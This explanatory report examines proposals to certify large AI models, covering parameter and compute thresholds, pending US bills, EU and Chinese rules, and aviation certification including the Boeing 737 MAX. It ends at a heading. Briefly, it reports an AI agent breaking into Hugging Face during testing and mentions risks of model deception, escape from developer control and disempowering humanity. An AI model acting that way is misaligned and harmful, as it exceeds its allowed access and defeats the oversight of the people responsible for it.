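# Mandatory certification of large AI models, and parameter count as its trigger

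## What is a parameter, and what does it mean to certify an AI model?

Under mandatory certification, nobody may sell or use a product until an authorised body has found that it meets a stated standard. Governments already regulate airliners and prescription drugs this way, and some legislators, researchers and AI companies want to extend the practice to powerful AI models. In its simplest form, the rule would bar developers from releasing a model with more than 10 billion parameters without a safety certificate.

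That rule has two parts. The trigger, 10 billion parameters, determines which models need certification, and the standard is what a model must then meet to pass. Either can fail while the other works. A certifier might have excellent tests for whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but if the model that would do so has 8 billion parameters, its developer never has to apply and nobody runs the tests. Or the trigger might catch every dangerous model, but the certifier's tests overlook the danger. Legislators can fix the first problem by changing the number or the quantity it refers to, but fixing the second requires better tests.

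### Counting parameters

Most current AI models are neural networks, which use a very long series of multiplications and additions to turn an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as the next word. Parameters are the numbers in that arithmetic that training adjusts. Nearly all are weights, each of which multiplies one incoming number. The rest are mostly biases, which the network adds to the result.

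In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the layer needs 1,000 × 1,000, or one million, weights. If every output also has a bias, the layer has 1,001,000 parameters. About 10,000 such layers would make a model of 10 billion parameters. Real models have fewer but much larger layers. Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta with about 7 billion parameters, has 32 layers, each containing several tables of weights. According to the dimensions in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024), one of these tables connects 4,096 numbers to 11,008 others, so it contains about 45 million weights.

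A developer knows a model's parameter count as soon as the design is settled, because ordinary training changes the parameters' values, which start out random, but not their number.

The parameter count still needs a definition. A language model has a table that converts each item of its vocabulary into a list of numbers (an embedding), and some researchers leave that table out of the count. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, left it out because this made the mathematical patterns they were studying cleaner. The omission hardly matters in a very large model, but it could matter near the legal limit. A vocabulary of 100,000 items with 4,096 numbers each adds about 410 million parameters, enough to put a model with 9.8 billion other parameters over the limit.

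### Tokens and training compute

Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers now commonly train them on trillions of tokens. In pre-training, the main phase of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law article, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled.

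For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, a short formula gives the approximate total:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six comes from two steps. In the forward pass, the network makes its prediction, using each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which is two operations per parameter for each token. The backward pass then works out how much each parameter contributed to the error. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that this takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, which adds four more. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) gives the same breakdown and multiplies by the number of times the developer goes through the data, because using the same text twice takes twice as much computation.

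A model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens therefore takes

6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

Compute also depends on the number of training tokens, so the parameter count alone does not determine it. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) calculated the compute for several real models. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, came to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another had only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which came to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1.7 times as much. Both models used more compute than the 10-billion-parameter example above. That example would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply.

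The formula is approximate. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* finds that a fuller count of operations for three Llama 2 models is 12 to 20 per cent higher. The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. Another method is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they actually achieved. The Commission applied this to a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 hours of chip time. Assuming the chips ran at half their peak speed, it estimated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is nearly eleven times the compute of the worked example, although the model is a tenth of the size.

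People also disagree about which operations to include. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. The AI Act also counts other operations, including later training and the production of artificial training data. If a developer generates 100 private samples and keeps the best ten, the Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate all 100. They exclude safety testing and failed experiments. These details matter to regulators because models trained with more compute generally perform better, a pattern researchers describe with "scaling laws".

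### Mixture-of-experts, distillation, fine-tuning and open weights

A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. It therefore has both a total parameter count and an active count, which is the number of parameters used for any one token. The compute formula uses the active count, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) specifies. For example, a model with 40 billion total parameters, 5 billion of them active, takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 1 trillion tokens, half as much as the dense model with 10 billion parameters. A statute that mentions "10 billion parameters" has to specify which count applies.

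Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out in *Beyond FLOPs* that it can produce strong capabilities with a fraction of the usual compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller model's total, even though the smaller model benefits from it.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as legal documents or examples of polite answers. It changes what the model does but normally not its parameter count. The company that fine-tunes a model may well not be the one that developed it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, such a company takes on the duties of a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 10-billion-parameter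 example, a third is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 330 billion tokens of further training. Most fine-tuning uses far less.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In a draft statute, the policy writer Dean W. Ball distinguishes this from an open-source release, in which the developer also releases the code and training data, and from hosted inference. Inference is the use of a trained model to produce answers. When a developer hosts it, the parameters stay on the developer's machines and users only send requests. The difference matters for certification because a certifier examines one particular set of parameters, and anyone who has downloaded them can change them afterward.

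### Certification and its neighbours

Certification here means a formal finding about a particular model. It is mandatory if the developer may not go ahead without it. The certifier may be a government agency or a private firm authorised by the government. Model legislation from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, takes the second approach. Independent auditors would evaluate developers of frontier systems (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) and certify that sufficient safeguards exist.

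Similar rules often appear in the same bills as mandatory certification. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) sorts most American proposals into disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing.

Disclosure rules require developers to give the public certain information. One example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, the largest developers must publish a framework for managing risk and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but no official has to approve the model.

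Under registration, a developer gives the information to the government. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Guha and colleagues liken registration to ticking a box, since its purpose is to let officials know what exists and respond if something goes wrong. They add that the line between registration and licensing is not always clear. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits before it agrees to "register" a pesticide, so the registration is effectively a licence.

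In an audit, someone other than a system's developer or user checks whether the system complies with a rule or standard. New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers responsible for bias audits of the automated tools they use in hiring. An audit on its own may end with a report, but certification normally includes something like an audit and then requires the certifier to approve or reject the system based on it.

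Licensing causes the most confusion, because writers on AI use the word both for permission to release a model and for permission to operate as a business. The first means the same as certification. An example of the second is the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023, a bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham. It would require platforms that are dominant by users and sales, including those that offer generative AI, to hold a licence to operate. Such a regulator examines a company's conduct and makes no separate finding on each model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has published an argument for moving in this direction, which holds that a frontier AI statute should target large developers instead of models or uses. A company licence also needs a trigger, but that trigger depends on features of the company, so it need not involve parameter counts.

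Liability applies after harm occurs. Under liability alone, a developer needs no permission to release a model, but an injured person can sue. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the developer took reasonable care to prevent harm it could have foreseen. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that a court might treat a very large amount of training compute as one sign that serious harm was foreseeable. Liability can exist alongside certification.

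### Two ways for a trigger to go wrong

Proposals to certify large models use parameter count as a proxy for risk, because risk is hard to measure and parameters are easy to count. Size is not harmful in itself, and as with any proxy, a threshold based on parameter count will put some models on the wrong side.

Over-inclusion means requiring certificates for models that pose little risk. Under the 10-billion rule, a 12-billion-parameter model that only translates weather bulletins would need one. Its developer would bear the cost and delay, and the certifier would have less time for more dangerous models.

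Under-inclusion means missing models that pose much risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a tool that designs molecules for drug discovery. Researchers changed its goal from avoiding toxicity to seeking it, and in less than six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidate molecules. Some were known toxic agents, and others were new compounds with predicted toxicity as high or higher. The article presents the case as a warning that smaller, specialised models can be dangerous. Developers can also cause under-inclusion deliberately. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, describe a developer who builds several models below a compute threshold and combines their outputs. The same method would work against a parameter threshold, for example with two models of 9 billion parameters each.

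Moving the threshold usually reduces one error but increases the other. If legislators raise it to 100 billion parameters, they exempt the weather translator, but also every dangerous model between 10 and 100 billion. To reduce both errors, they need a proxy that tracks risk more closely or a second test alongside the first. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposed the second option, as Quartz reported in June 2026. Its proposal would require independent testing only if a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP and its developer either earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The financial condition would exempt small developers however much compute they used, which would cause some under-inclusion.

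The AI Act allows exceptions to its compute threshold in both directions. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP may argue to the Commission that the model lacks the capabilities presumed above that threshold, and if the Commission agrees, the additional duties no longer apply. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Both routes require someone to examine the individual model, which the numerical trigger was meant to avoid.

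## Who has proposed mandatory certification, and what does the law require now?

No law in the United States requires a developer to obtain a safety certificate before releasing an AI model, and the European Union does not require one for general-purpose models. China has a similar requirement for chatbots and other AI services open to the public. Of the bills before the US Congress at the start of December 2026, two would make release depend on a government review of the model. Most of the others would let developers release models without permission but give officials some power to stop a dangerous one.

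### Early proposals, 2017 to 2024

The lawyer Andrew Tutt argued for certification in his 2017 article "An FDA for Algorithms". He thought lawsuits and criminal law would not be enough to regulate complex algorithms. He wanted a federal agency to keep certain kinds off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with new medicines.

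In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. At the same hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's before wide deployment. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead. That September, the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework under which an independent body would license the developers of advanced general-purpose models.

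Senator John Thune preferred a lighter approach. Under the bill he and Amy Klobuchar introduced in November 2023, companies would have certified their own compliance with federal standards for AI systems used in especially consequential decisions. Self-certification lets officials punish a company for a false statement, but it doesn't require anyone else to confirm that the system meets the standard.

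The first version of California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, also relied on the developer's word. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to decide whether it could rule out certain hazardous capabilities. If it could not, it would have had to follow a list of safety requirements and certify its compliance to a new state office each year. Later amendments removed the office and added outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing, among other things, that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

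The Center for AI Policy's model legislation was stricter on this point because independent auditors, not developers, would certify that safeguards were sufficient. S. 5616, a related bill introduced in the U.S. Congress by the end of 2024, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

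### Bills that would make developers wait

Hawley and Blumenthal followed up in September 2025 with a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without taking part. On request, developers would have to hand over the system's code, training data and parameters, and details of how they trained it. The fine for deploying without complying, or for refusing to take part, would be at least $1 million a day.

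The programme resembles certification but has no pass mark. The Department would test for risks such as loss of control, deception and use as a weapon, then report what it found to the developer. The ban on deployment applies only to developers who fail to take part or to supply the materials. A developer that had done both could release the system despite an alarming report, or before receiving any report. The ban also covers only access outside the developer's custody, including open-source release, so a company could still use a system internally, although it would already have a duty to take part in the programme.

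The sponsors treated the programme as a way to find out what a permanent system should look like. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan that recommends standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Testing first makes some sense, because a certifier needs a written standard to apply. It also means that the bill would be a mandatory testing law for at least the first year. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a page that tracks the bill, lists no action after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day of its introduction. Even so, a draft bill from the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn contains a title whose headings match the Hawley-Blumenthal programme.

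The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, comes closer to certification. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence and protects government communications, would review covered models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Before first releasing a covered model, the developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

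The NSA would have 30 days for its review, which it could extend by another 30. In general, the developer could deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from indefinite delays, but an understaffed agency would let models through without examining them. A substantial modification would require a new review, which amounts to recertification. Gottheimer wants the government to do the work because, he argues, private testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances. In December the bill was still before two House committees.

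The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would permanently prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could carry out a plan to disempower humanity. For advanced systems short of that, it would combine a pause with a system of approval. Development would stop until a new federal agency had written clear rules and set up processes for reviewing models, according to the sponsors' summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

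After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would also need authorisation to develop them. The new department could inspect models before release and order that dangerous ones be modified, disconnected from the internet or made inoperable. A company that broke the rules could lose its authorisation to operate, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compare that maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

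This is the only pending bill that clearly mandates certification in the strict sense. A government department would write the standard and judge models against it, and a model could not lawfully be deployed without the department's approval. The bill leaves the department to decide what a model must show to pass. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

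Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has published a framework that also puts a check before release, though it is not yet a bill. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would write standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Independent auditors would then verify that developers meet the federal safeguards before they release covered models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents the proposal as six principles to guide legislation, so a law based on it could either make a favourable audit a condition of release, which would be certification by private firms, or only require developers to undergo an audit before release.

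### Bills that would let officials stop a model

The FRONTIER Act has the most developed scheme of outside review. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 after circulating a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill's duties increase with the developer's size.

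Every developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks by the time it deploys the model. Large developers would also have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and undergo an independent audit of their compliance each year. The very largest would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO would have continuous access to unredacted records and would assess whether the developer's precautions are good enough, judging them by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

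The proposal has most of what certification needs: a licensed body, a stated benchmark and a formal assessment. But in Trahan's summary, no developer has to wait for a favourable assessment before deploying a model. If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewing a final order requires a new finding. The Secretary must justify the order at a hearing, and the developer can appeal to the federal courts in Washington. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

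The FRONTIER Act would therefore put the burden of proof on the government, which would have to show that a model is dangerous. Certification under the Sanders-Casar bill would put it on the developer, who would have to satisfy the department before deploying. This difference matters a lot for AI because the evidence about a new model is often thin, and a lack of evidence would keep a model off the market only under the Sanders-Casar bill. However, the emergency power would apply earlier than most certification proposals, since the Secretary could halt a model that is still in training or that only the developer's own staff use.

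The bill's future form is uncertain. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But Trahan has been reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to help build new ones with little human involvement. The original would have stopped states from adding their own duties on these subjects, while hers would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She published a summary of the changes on 19 November, but there was still no bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

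Anthropic's proposal resembles the FRONTIER Act but makes it harder for the government to intervene. The company published a framework in June 2026 and later shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the bill, which would require covered developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

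The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The government would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Under the FRONTIER Act, by comparison, the Secretary could issue the order first and defend it in court afterwards. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed caused harm on the scale the test requires. The power might still be useful, because the test concerns the harm a model might do, but a judge would probably seldom have a comparable past case to go by.

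Anthropic's draft would thus require outside evaluation and provide an emergency brake, but it would not require approval before release. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July.

Thune and Klobuchar have been revising their 2023 Senate bill with Ted Cruz, the chair of the Commerce Committee, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The senators had not published a text by mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks, says the bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing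 catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

A power to block models becomes certification only if someone has to examine every covered model before release. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar said that any agreement must make developers work with government experts to test and verify their models, which would move the bill closer to certification. Senator Mark Warner objected, in an interview with Reuters published in The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*, that much of the draft was about reporting incidents after they happen. Warner has since introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with two other Democrats, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. His July 2026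 policy framework also proposes a NIST-led process to test and verify models, according to Crowell & Moring.

The AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require operators of the most expensive commercial systems to keep the ability to shut them down and to report serious incidents within 15 days, after which the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. It would not require a finding that a system is safe. The sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill as introduced might well not have applied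 to it. Most certification proposals would have the same gap because they take effect at public release.

Campaign groups have asked for more than these bills offer, though not always for certification. In September 2026 a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The coalition also asked for more examination of models before deployment, including deployment inside the company. It did not say that a model must pass an audit before its developer may use it.

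None of these bills is likely to become law in its present form. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 must be reintroduced in the next one. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and the new members include Scott Wiener, who wants federal safety standards with independent verification. But President Trump has resisted calls for more federal oversight and can veto what the new Congress passes.

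### What American law requires now

Federal testing before release is voluntary. A June 2026 executive order directs agencies to develop a framework under which developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

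The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September is voluntary as well. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. If the auditor finds serious faults, the finding has no legal effect on the model's release.

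State laws require disclosure and audits but not certification. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes duties similar to those in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), including reporting safety incidents to the state (Mondaq, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*).

Illinois's SB 315 goes further, requiring annual third-party audits from 2028. It is the only one of the three state laws on frontier models to require third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Virginia's law only directs state officials to study the feasibility and effects of a system of independent verification organisations. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new duties of this kind, and Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as its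 targets.

California has also considered who should check AI models. AB 1405 concerns a state register for AI auditors. Early versions of SB 813 proposed voluntary certification by private bodies designated by the state. A certificate would have helped a developer defend itself if someone later sued over harm the model had caused. Developers could have released a model without one and accepted the greater legal risk, so those with the most to fear from an examination could have avoided it.

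### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act places duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, assess and reduce the risks they pose to society at large, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. Providers do the testing themselves or hire someone else to do it, and they may release a model without the European Commission's approval.

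Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Like the Commerce Secretary under the FRONTIER Act, the Commission may act against a model, but the provider does not have to wait for it before releasing the model.

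The AI Act does require certification in the strict sense, but only for particular uses of AI. Providers must show that a system classed as high-risk, such as one that screens job applicants, meets the Act's requirements before they sell it. Most will assess their own systems, but an independent body must examine and certify some, including certain biometric systems. These rules do not apply yet.

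China comes nearest to requiring approval before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, anyone offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and its local offices review the filing and may test the service themselves, and a company cannot properly launch a public chatbot until they accept the filing. Guha and colleagues found that American pesticide registration similarly blurs the distinction between notifying a regulator and getting its approval.

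The 2024 technical standard *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* requires companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. They must test the service on at least 1,000 of these, drawn at random, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. The standard also sets a minimum refusal rate for questions the service ought not to answer and a maximum refusal rate for harmless ones. Regulators had accepted about 300 services by the end of 2024, so a government can evidently require and carry out reviews of many AI products before launch.

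Chinese officials, however, mostly check for different risks from those American legislators have in mind. Their list includes content that goes against "core socialist values", discrimination, and violations of commercial and personal rights. A model could pass these checks and still help a skilled user attack a computer network. The rules also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover a dangerous model during training or internal use. They apply to models of any size, because the trigger is offering a service to the public.

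## How does aviation certify aircraft, and why did it move away from weight limits?

Governments have certified aircraft designs since the 1920s. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges each new airliner design against written rules before airlines may carry passengers in it. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a similar system for AI models, counts two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with over ten million flights a year. In January 2025, after that count, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators did not trace the accident to the airliner's design.

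For decades, aviation regulators also used size, measured by weight, to decide which rules apply to an aircraft. They have recently stopped using weight in several places, for reasons relevant to any law that would sort AI models by parameter count.

### From application to airworthiness certificate

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases. A manufacturer first briefs the agency on the proposed aircraft and applies for a type certificate, which approves a design, and a production certificate, which approves a factory's ability to build it. The manufacturer and the FAA then agree on the certification basis, the list of rules the design must satisfy. If no existing rule fits a new feature, the FAA can write a special condition. It can also grant an exemption or accept an alternative that it finds equally safe.

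Next, the manufacturer drafts a plan for each rule, stating whether it will prove compliance by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA checks that these methods, called the means of compliance, are technically sound. It also agrees on acceptance criteria with the manufacturer before the main tests begin, so that neither side can easily change the criteria once the results are in.

During testing, the manufacturer supplies engineering data and flies the aircraft, while the FAA inspects prototypes and checks compliance. The law separates the applicant's "showing" from the regulator's "finding". Under the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, the applicant must show that it meets every requirement, tell the FAA how it showed this, and sign a statement certifying that it has complied. The FAA must then make its own finding, although it often delegates this to the manufacturer's employees,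 as in the Boeing 737 MAX case.

GlobalSpec's *Airworthiness* notes that a type certificate does not allow anyone to fly. Each aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines an airworthiness approval as a document certifying that the aircraft matches its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.

A major change to a certified design needs its own approval, often a supplemental type certificate, according to the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly everything again, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate. If an accident or inspection reveals a danger in aircraft already flying, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires owners to inspect, repair or modify the aircraft, or to stop flying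 them.

### Worse failures must be rarer

For large aircraft, how rigorous the safety case must be depends on what would happen if a system failed. Engineers classify each possible failure by its worst credible effect, and FAA guidance gives a limit for each class on how often such a failure may occur. DO-178C, a 2011 industry standard that the FAA accepts as a means of compliance, has a parallel scale for software.

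| Effect of the failure | Allowed frequency | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually many deaths and loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or a few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
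| Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. Historically, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the rate of one per 10 million hours equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each.

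No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers combine the measured failure rates of its components. If each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A system that becomes dangerous only when both fail can therefore meet the limit for catastrophic failures, but a system that depends on one sensor cannot. The FAA also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, whatever its estimated probability.

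This arithmetic doesn't work for software, because code doesn't wear out. A mistake in the code produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise. DO-178C therefore sets objectives for how developers write, review and test the program, instead of assigning a failure rate. At level A, for example, they must show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome on its own, while at level C they only need to run every statement at least once.

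The level depends on the consequences of failure, not the number of lines of code, so a short program that can move an airliner's tail may be level A and a huge entertainment system level E. The method fails if someone misjudges those consequences, as happened with the 737 MAX.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to a 1967 type certificate, after delegating much of the work to Boeing. American law lets the FAA authorise private individuals and companies to make findings on its behalf, because the agency has too few engineers to check every detail. A unit of Boeing employees performed this role for the company's aircraft. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to the unit, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Officials favoured further delegation, and the third edition of a certification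 guide from industry and the FAA described a future with "progressively less direct involvement of the FAA" in applicants' compliance work.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, when two kinds of measurement indicated a steep manoeuvre, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, stopped using one of the two measurements and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could now activate repeatedly based on a single sensor's reading.

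Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. If the company had classed it as catastrophic, the rule against single points of failure would have prohibited relying on one sensor. Investigators for the House Transportation Committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing did not report the simulator result to the FAA.

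The company also admitted, in a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. They had concealed that MCAS could now operate at low speed, so the group left MCAS out of its training report, and airlines' manuals did not explain it. Other FAA staff knew about parts of the redesign. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the agency had received the information in fragments, and that this made it hard for anyone there to see the redesign's whole effect.

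On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond, but it did not mention MCAS. In December the FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 more people died.

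Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020 under a directive requiring MCAS to compare two sensors, to activate only once per event, and never to overpower the pilots.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the following month. One provision, reproduced by CustomsMobile, required the FAA to revise its procedures so that anyone amending an airliner's type certificate discloses all known new systems and changes to existing ones in a single document at the start. The law also bars the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will behave. The FAA can still delegate work to a manufacturer's employees, but it must approve each one, and the manufacturer may not interfere with their work.

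### Why small airplanes stopped being classed by weight

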